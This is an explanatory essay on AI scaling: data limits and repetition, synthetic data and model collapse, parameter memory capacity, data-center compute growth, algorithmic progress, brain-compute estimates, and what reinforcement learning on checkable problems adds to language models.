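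This formula overestimates the value of repeated data, because it cannot describe a loss that rises. With enough repetition, the loss rises as the model starts to memorize accidental details of its training text, which is known as overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a penalty to Hoffmann's formula that grows with the number of extra passes over the data and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. In one test, with 500 million tokens and a fixed compute budget, the best choice under Muennighoff's formula was 950 million parameters and seven passes, while under the new formula it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. After training, the second model had the lower perplexity, 17.7 against 19.3.

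Chai and Xiong measured the value of repetition more directly by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after about five passes. Five passes are therefore worth about three times the original text, compared with 4.5 times under Muennighoff's formula. Three times is at the bottom of the range that Epoch AI assumed, so its estimate of the stock of text may be somewhat too large.

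Larger models also gain less from repeating a fixed body of text. When Chai and Xiong increased model size from 127 million to 2 billion parameters without adding text, the best number of passes through it fell from about fifteen to four. A laboratory that runs out of text and keeps enlarging its model would be in the same position.

Better training can recover some of the loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how well a laboratory could do with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. They raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero to discourage memorization, up to 30 times its usual level. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. The standard method would have needed 3.75 times as much text to match the average of five models. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite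 size raised the figure to 5.17.

With a 3.75-fold gain at the largest scale, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful as 1,100 trillion, enough for the last row of the table, but training would take far more compute. Kim and colleagues tested at most 1.6 billion tokens, nearly 200,000 times less than Epoch's estimate of the stock. Their curves suggest that the advantage would persist, but nobody has published a test near that size.

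Repetition is even more effective when a pretrained model learns from worked examples of long reasoning. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for the same number of training steps, many passes over 200 examples beat a single pass over larger sets. Such examples probably teach a model how to use what it learned in pretraining, which would explain why so few are enough.

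### Better text, video and private messages

Filtering makes the average token more useful but uses up the stock sooner. When Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of their text that an existing model predicted best, and made nearly two training passes over it, their models did better on English tasks. Removing duplicates did not help. Villalobos and colleagues expected little from selection because it had helped less than tripling the training set in earlier experiments. Patel and Han's twelvefold saving from better data suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for small models.

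Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web holds the equivalent of 300 trillion tokens in images and 1,350 trillion in video, counting an image or a second of video as about 30 tokens. Together that is about three times the raw text. But if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the images and video would last less than two years, even if a language model learned as much from video as from text. Private messages and closed social networks might add another 2,000 trillion tokens, enough for about a year and a half more. Using them would violate people's privacy, and competing companies hold the data.

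### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which is text that models generate, is plentiful. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. This text is useful for training only if other models can learn from it.

Kang and colleagues had a model rewrite web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. Training on the rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the original web pages. But when the training sets were large, models trained on one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Part of this gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, because the comparison used unfiltered web text, so a laboratory that already filters its data carefully should expect a smaller gain.

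In a later paper, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues rewrote each document up to 32 times. This helped their small model as much as having 1.48 times as much original text, and further rewriting seemed likely to add little. For the rewriting they used a version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained on vastly more text, so their model was learning from a better one, which a laboratory with the world's best model cannot do. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which rephrased good web pages for training runs of around a trillion tokens, reports substantial gains over other public synthetic data but finds "no silver bullet".

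Rewriting cannot add a fact that neither the original page nor the rewriting model contains, but it can help a new model learn more from the same facts. Kim and colleagues trained a model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained an identical new model on the original and generated text together. The second model did better than the first, although neither was trained on any other data.

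### Model collapse

The same loop can make models worse. Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" for the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarizes their simplest case. A program draws a sample from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to the sample, and repeats the process with the new curve. The curve eventually narrows to a single point. With samples of 100 and the usual fitting method, the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average, so 37% is left after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

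When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare cases disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions an unusual event, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the event cannot pass it on to the next model.

In this procedure, each generation's output replaces the data before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares this with adding the output to a growing pool that still includes the original human data. Replacing the data led towards collapse, while accumulating it avoided collapse in models of several kinds and sizes. In a simplified mathematical case, the error stayed below a fixed limit however many rounds there were, because each new batch is a smaller share of the pool. The tenth batch, for example, is a tenth of it. If the error a batch adds is proportional to the square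 of its share, the total error is proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

Some researchers disagree. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work in which collapse persists in mixed data, and an argument that accumulation only delays it unless fresh human data is added in every round. Researchers may partly disagree about what counts as collapse, since an error can stay within a limit and still be larger than with human data alone. Kang and colleagues found no damage from one round of training on rewritten web pages, but mixtures that included invented textbooks did show patterns that the theory predicts. Total collapse seems unlikely for a laboratory that keeps its human text and chooses what to add. A gradual loss of rare cases is more plausible and would be harder to notice.

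### Answers that a program can check

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answers. Suppose a model solves hard problems in 1% of its attempts. In 100,000 attempts, it produces 1,000 correct solutions and 99,000 wrong ones. If the solutions are proofs, a proof-checking program passes only the correct ones, and training on those teaches the next model to solve problems the first rarely could. If another model checks the solutions instead, and approves every correct one and 5% of the wrong ones, 4,950 wrong solutions also get through, and 83% of the new training data is wrong.

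Villalobos and colleagues gave the examples of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems. They were unsure whether the method would work for ordinary prose and other areas where output is harder to check.

In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) presents this argument as a debate between an invented skeptic and an invented believer. The skeptic estimates that training a model able to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and 100,000 times more text than exists. The believer replies that a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can learn from its successes until most of its attempts succeed. By Epoch's later estimate of how much text exists, the skeptic's model would need only about 2,000 times more. The 10³⁵ figure also looks much too high now, because OpenAI's models have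 produced the mathematical results that Pachocki describes and no laboratory has used anything near that much compute.

### What people have not written down

Skilled people leave a lot out when they write. A recipe may tell the cook to knead until the dough is ready, and an experienced nurse may be unable to explain why a patient looks worse. More web pages would mostly repeat the same omissions.

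Failures are also scarce in text. Scientific papers mostly describe experiments that worked, and published code rarely shows the failed attempts that came before it. Forums and bug reports contain some of these failures, but finished work gives a model few examples of people noticing a mistake and undoing it.

Kim and colleagues tried to reconstruct some of the missing reasoning. They split each document at up to 32 points and had a model write out the thoughts that might lead from one part to the next. This helped as much as having 1.80 times as much original text, compared with 1.48 times for rewriting. The added thoughts may account for only part of the difference, since joining all the rewritten versions of a page into one long document gave 1.64 times.

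Text also describes the results of people's actions, and almost never the results of the model's own. A model that makes a mistake halfway through a task may end up in a situation that no competent author ever got into, so its training text will contain little guidance on what to do next. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably need to learn from interaction to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

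| What a model lacks | Would more ordinary text help? | What else could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Rare facts that people have published | Yes | Better search and less aggressive filtering |
| Knowledge of small languages and narrow specialties | A little, because not much exists | Related text, or writers paid to produce more |
| Practice on problems with checkable answers | A little | Generated attempts and a reliable checker |
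| Unwritten know-how | Hardly | Recordings and demonstrations by skilled people |
| Experience of failure and correction | Hardly | Logs of work in progress |
| The results of its own actions | No | Acting and observing what happens |

Fixing the last three shortages may not require data on the scale of the web. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, but this would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which makes it a poor way to buy ordinary text. Specialized text may be needed in much smaller amounts. When Kim and colleagues gave an existing model further training in mathematics, eight versions working together did slightly better after 4 billion well-used tokens than a single version did after 73 billion, although the eight versions' training settings were also better tuned. At the same typing speed, about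 460 people could write 4 billion tokens in a year. Experts think more slowly than they type, so more people would be needed, but a large company could afford to pay them.

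## What would larger models and more compute yield?

However good the training text is, a model can store only as much of it as its parameters have room for. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on biographies of as many as 20 million invented people with random birthdays, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, a model could learn them only by memorizing them, and the researchers could calculate how many bits that took. (One bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a coin landed heads or tails.) Models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

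At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters can store 2 trillion bits, or 250 gigabytes. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so the model would have room for about 140 times as much. But models learn less efficiently from web text than from clean biographies. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared only 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a label, such as a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two.

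The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on the experiment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings of tokens and got about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model could memorize 450 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for very small models memorizing random labels, which would be 100 gigabytes for a trillion parameters. None of these experiments used a model close to that size.

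Even 450 gigabytes is far less than the training text. By Chinchilla's rule, a trillion-parameter model should train on 20 trillion tokens, or about 80 terabytes, nearly 180 times as much. Text can't be compressed that much, so the model has to discard most of the details and keep patterns that apply to many texts. Morris and colleagues observed this on a small scale. Their models memorized passages until they reached capacity, and as the training set grew further, they memorized less and generalized more. Limited capacity is probably part of the reason models learn general patterns at all.

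### Facts and skills

Larger models keep their advantage in facts much longer than their advantage in skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models of publicly known size on 1,400 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily each time the number of parameters multiplied, but hardly rose over time among models of the same size. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on tests such as MMLU. If factual recall had improved at that rate, scores at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The actual rise was 0.13 points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, but an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a provincial museum, takes up the same number of bits in any model.

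This is a weak argument for the necessity claim, because a model with a search tool can look up the museum. Stored knowledge still has some advantages over searching. A doctor who remembers a rare disease may recognize it in a patient, while one who has never heard of it would not know what to look for.

A language model also uses its parameters to calculate. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the one before. More layers allow more steps in a row before the model chooses its next token, and wider layers let it keep track of more things at once, such as what each of a dozen characters in a story knows. A model can also take more steps without being larger by writing down intermediate results and continuing from them.

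### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary ("dense") model uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, in each layer. A small network called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to only a few of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion on any one token. At two operations per parameter, it needs about 64 billion operations per token, while a dense model of the same size would need 2 trillion.

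A mixture-of-experts model can store most of what a dense model of the same total size can. Allen-Zhu and Li found that one with 32 experts, which used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, could store only 1.3 times less. Li found that total parameters predict what such a model knows better than active parameters do. But mixture-of-experts models often perform worse overall than dense models of the same total size, and Allen-Zhu and Li say a lack of storage is probably not the reason. A more likely reason is that mixture-of-experts models do less calculation on each token.

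All the experts also have to be in memory, because the model may use any of them for the next token. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters fill a terabyte, which takes thirteen Nvidia H100 chips. A company has to pay for those chips as long as people use the model, so it has a reason to keep models small to save on memory as well as on computing each answer.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released a very large model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025 and then backed away from it. It cost customers 15 times as much per input token as GPT-4o and 10 times as much per output token, which probably reflects its size, according to Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. Its pretraining went about as well as could be predicted. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a curve to the test scores of eight Llama 3 models of different sizes, and GPT-4.5, which used ten times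 GPT-4's pretraining compute, landed on or above the curve. But Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times more than the one before. Until late 2024, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then improved post-training so much that a laboratory could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods would perform as well as one given $200 million and $2 million with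 the old ones.

This shows that a better model doesn't always need a larger training run, but not that compute has stopped mattering. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The saving was also partly a one-time gain, because it came from enlarging a training stage that had used very little compute. Once that stage uses as much compute as pretraining, tripling it requires a large increase in total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published the figure needed to check this.

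It is also hard to decide which compute to count. If a large model generates training text for a small one, some of the large model's compute arguably belongs in the small model's total.

### How fast is compute growing?

The best public evidence on compute now comes from data centers, because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses satellite images and permits to estimate how much power each site can supply to its computers. In November 2026 the largest was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 with 946 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. About four in five of the estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual capacity.

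Measured by computing power, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, which is a factor of 3.3 a year. The leading site had the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, and Epoch AI now credits Abilene with about a million. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a company used a million of them for 100 days at 40% of their full speed, it could train a model with

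10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations

That is about seven times the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025. However, most companies divide their sites among many jobs rather than using a whole site for one run.

Growth in computing power at the largest site may soon slow. Epoch AI projects that the largest site will have 3.7 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2028, up from a projected 1.1 million in July 2026, which is a doubling every ten months instead of every seven. The projection may be too low because it includes only sites where construction has begun.

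Past growth in compute also drew on existing chip-making capacity, which AI companies can take over only once. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes a thousandfold increase in the world's AI computing capacity since early 2022 partly to the huge chip industry that already existed, because factories that made graphics chips for video games could switch to AI. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimated that AI chips took up about 15% of chip-making capacity. Fewer than three doublings would bring that share to 100%, and further growth would then have to wait for new factories. Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow around 2029 and AI progress to slow perhaps two or three years later. AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory that only three companies make in quantity.

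Electricity is another constraint. IFP, an American think tank, calls new power capacity the key technological barrier to building 5-gigawatt sites in the United States, and recommends that companies generate power on site rather than wait for the grid. OpenAI said in April 2026 that it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts of American capacity years early, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Much of that must be contracts for future sites, because all 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks worldwide total 15.7 gigawatts. OpenAI has paused a British project because of energy costs.

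A single run on so many chips is also hard to manage. OpenAI had to spread GPT-4.5's training over several clusters because no one cluster was large enough, and its chief system architect said another tenfold increase would mainly require fault tolerance. If each chip failed once in ten years, a run on a million chips would have a failure about every five minutes.

Money may run out before any of these. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. Genewein and colleagues report that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would cost about $50 billion after five years and $300 billion after seven. Only a company with enormous revenue, or with investors who expect such revenue, could pay for that.

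### Could better methods replace more compute?

If compute stops growing, progress will depend on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers measure this by working out how much compute an old method would need to match a new one. If the new method reaches a certain loss with 10²³ operations and the old one needs 3 × 10²³, the compute-equivalent gain is 3.

Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, largely because they measure different things. The threefold estimate comes from the loss of pretrained language models between 2012 and 2023. Another estimate that Genewein and colleagues cite, based on scores on many benchmarks, is sixfold. Aaron Scher's 2025 post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* gives the highest estimate. It looks at how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls once some model already has it.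 Catching up is easier than reaching a new level first, because developers know that the goal is possible and can train on the output of stronger models. The 60-fold estimate is therefore a poor guide to how fast anyone will reach a new level. The choice of estimate matters because, over four years, threefold gains multiply to 81 and 60-fold gains to about 13 million.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. It adds that much of the gain may come from better data, as Patel and Han found in their small models, so "algorithmic" may be the wrong word.

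A more serious problem for anyone who hopes that better methods can replace compute is that some improvements help only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the earlier standard. In small models, the transformer and all the later refinements they tested cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. But as they increased the compute, the transformer's loss fell faster than the LSTM's, and the gap widened to a factor of 29.

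When extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the gain from the change of design was a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's proportions of parameters and data to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes counted contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. By this account, most of the apparent progress came from the first two changes, which became more valuable as laboratories bought more chips for larger training runs. Genewein and colleagues instead describe the history as many small improvements that add up.

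Gundlach extrapolates a long way, from models with at most 29 million parameters. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the slopes is a quarter larger or smaller than measured. But hardly anyone has tried to tune LSTMs at large scale, and they might do better than the extrapolated curve. The study also stops in 2023, before the main advances in reinforcement learning.

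If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a laboratory can seem to make rapid progress without inventing anything. The efficiency advantage of a mixture-of-experts transformer over an LSTM grows about 63% a year because training runs keep growing, while its advantage over a dense transformer stays about twofold. It would also be misleading to multiply growth in hardware, spending and efficiency, as Genewein and colleagues do to get a tenfold increase in "effective compute" each year, because a slowdown in hardware and spending would also slow efficiency gains. And a method that helps only at large scale would look useless in a small experiment, so a laboratory short of compute might never find it.

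Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small, because AI companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year before, not with the methods of 2012. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, so the measured gain is a factor of 3.3. To remove the effect of scale, the company should run its 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at constant compute is a factor of 2.5, and most of the progress remains. Only the companies have the real numbers, which Davidson asks them to publish.

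Finding improvements also takes compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports suggesting that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. A company whose compute stopped growing could keep experimenting, but it could test fewer ideas at full scale. All this supports the claim that more compute would bring AGI sooner. It doesn't establish that compute must keep growing to reach AGI, because nobody has shown that research on a fixed stock of chips would get stuck before then.

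### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known general argument for scale in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. For decades, chess programmers tried to build grandmasters' knowledge into their programs. Then in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Sutton saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that built-in human knowledge helps at first but makes a system more complicated and less able to use additional compute. As compute gets cheaper, general methods such as search and learning overtake such systems. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers would prefer their own insights to matter more.

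The transformer fits this pattern well, since its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute. But Sutton's argument is about which methods to choose, and it doesn't imply that any particular method will keep improving until it reaches AGI. The transformer also had to be invented, because no amount of compute would have turned an LSTM into one. Sutton suggested in a 2025 interview that LLMs may turn out to be another example of the lesson, because systems that learn from their own experience could overtake models that depend so heavily on human text.

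### How much compute does a brain use?

The human brain is the only general intelligence we can examine, and it may learn with less compute than today's largest models. A common estimate is that it performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person's brain would perform about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. Training Chinchilla in 2022 took more than half that many, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the brain's total.

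If this is roughly right, companies already have enough compute for AGI but lack a method that uses it as well as the brain does. That counts against the claim that more compute is necessary. It also casts some doubt on the claim that more compute is sufficient, because systems trained with far more compute than a person uses in a lifetime still cannot do some things that people do.

The estimate is very uncertain, however. Joseph Carlsmith examined it in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its cells. On average, each passes on a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and imitating one signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations a second, and the high ones 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and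 put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

| Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Compared with a run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 times less |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 times less |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times less |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 2,000 times more |

Evolution complicates the comparison further because a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, starts with structure, drives and ways of learning shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biology, Ajeya Cotra estimated that repeating all of evolution's work would take about 10⁴¹ operations, far more than any computer can perform. Researchers should be able to search more efficiently than evolution did, so the estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

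The information we inherit through evolution must also be fairly compact. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and a trillion-parameter model can store over 300 times as much. The genome has no room for an encyclopedia or the strength of every synapse. It could hold a good plan for building a brain and good rules for learning, though short rules aren't necessarily easy to find.

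Today's methods could not come close to training a network the size of a brain. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the smallest such network has 10¹⁴ parameters. By Chinchilla's rule, training it would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations and 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable text. In her forecast, Cotra gave 65% of the weight to calculations like this one, of what it would take to train a brain-like network with methods similar to today's, and only 5% to the estimate based on a human lifetime.

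## What have reinforcement learning and longer reasoning added?

Reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning account for most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2024 the company released o1, its first model to combine long reasoning with RL on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works similarly, in January 2025 and published its method.

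### Training on problems with checkable answers

The training starts with a pretrained model, a collection of problems and a program that checks answers. In mathematics the program compares the model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, often 8 or 16, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The program gives each correct solution a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. The training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong solutions less probable.

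In DeepSeek's version, called GRPO, the size of each shift depends on how a solution compares with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns least from the problems furthest beyond its abilities.

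The reward depends only on the result, so nobody has to write out a solution. Training favors any habit that leads to more correct answers, such as checking a calculation or starting again when an approach fails. It also strengthens mistakes that happened to come before a correct answer.

Reinforcement learning (RL) took little compute at first. R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to RL, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*). OpenAI then used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

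### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

After reinforcement learning (RL), a model can make good use of much longer reasoning. It computes each new token from everything it has written so far, so a chain of 10,000 tokens gives it 10,000 rounds of calculation to try an approach, test the result and try another. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the first reasoning models gained less from RL itself than from the longer reasoning it made possible, which was about 30 times as long in one example.

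A model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each try independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 256 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or over 99%. Researchers call this chance pass@256, or pass@k for k tries. (A model that averages 2% over a hundred problems may not benefit from more tries, because it may always solve two of the problems and never the rest.) About five of the 256 answers would be correct, and they still have to be identified. A program that checks proofs or tests code can do that. Without one, a company can take the most common answer, but this works only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

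Tools reduce the reasoning a model has to do and give it outside information. A model can multiply two ten-digit numbers with one line of code instead of writing out many steps, any of which could go wrong. A harness can also run a program the model has written and return the error message so that the model can correct the program, repeating this as often as the budget allows.

### How gains grow with RL compute

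Khatri and colleagues carried out the first large study of how RL gains depend on compute, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a set of 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them, with 16 attempts at each. The success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

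C is the RL compute, R₀ the success rate before RL, and A the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a model that starts at 25% and has a ceiling of 61% reaches 43% when C equals M, 58% with ten times as much compute, and just under 61% with a hundred times as much.

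The researchers tested the formula by fitting it to the first half of a run and predicting the rest. In their longest run, of 100,000 chip-hours, the prediction closely matched the result. But the ceiling depended on how they trained the model. In one recipe, calculating the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, although removing this change from their final recipe made little difference. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger, mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small model using a sixth as much RL compute. RL therefore adds to the benefit of a larger model rather than replacing it.

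*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) similarly found that models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL. The loss predicted their results after a lot of RL more closely than their results before it. According to the same study, the performance ceiling can be estimated reliably only if the run is long enough for the curve to flatten. Each curve also applies to only one model and one set of problems. According to a review, *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), better problems and more reliable checking programs can raise the ceiling, while many other choices only change how quickly a model approaches it.

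RL may have no law as general as Hoffmann's. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games. Average scores were a poor basis for prediction, so the researchers rated the agents by how often each outscored the others on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in compute added 220 to 240 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means an agent with ten times the compute would outscore the other about four times in five. The trend held when extrapolated a hundredfold. But in one of the games the best model size did not always grow with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that a scaling law need not exist for every environment.

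### Does RL create new abilities?

A model may solve more problems after RL because it has learned something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by giving pretrained models and RL-trained versions of the same models many attempts at mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the pretrained models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did.

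Two invented problems show how a model can improve on average while the range of problems it can solve shrinks.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A per attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Problem B can drop out because, at a 2% success rate, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct solution. Those groups don't affect training, and the adjustments for other problems may make correct solutions to B even rarer.

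Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read an original model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the problems. The original model also gave high probability to solutions written by its RL version, though they checked only two problems. They concluded that RL makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did increase the range of problems a model could solve.

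Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change this. Khatri and colleagues describe a longer experiment, ProRL, in which researchers trained a small model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies beyond those of the original model.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems instead of the average. During RL, their model became able to solve some problems that it had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Much of this loss came late in training. On two hard benchmarks, training from the fifth pass through the problems to the twentieth raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They also tried training only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts,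 from which GRPO would have learned nothing, by making the wrong solutions less likely. This raised pass@256 above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, from 53% to 63%, but that is a gain of only three problems out of 30, and pass@256 hardly changed on the other three benchmarks.

Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement, raising pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds, they gave the model about twenty worked solutions from a teacher before RL, so the new ideas may have come from the teacher. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) agrees with Yue and colleagues that RL without such outside help mostly changes how often a model produces solutions it already had.

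*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how this could still produce abilities that look new. A long solution fails if any step is wrong. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If RL raises the success rate per step to 98%, the model will solve the problem in 36% of its attempts. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but for its users this amounts to a new ability.

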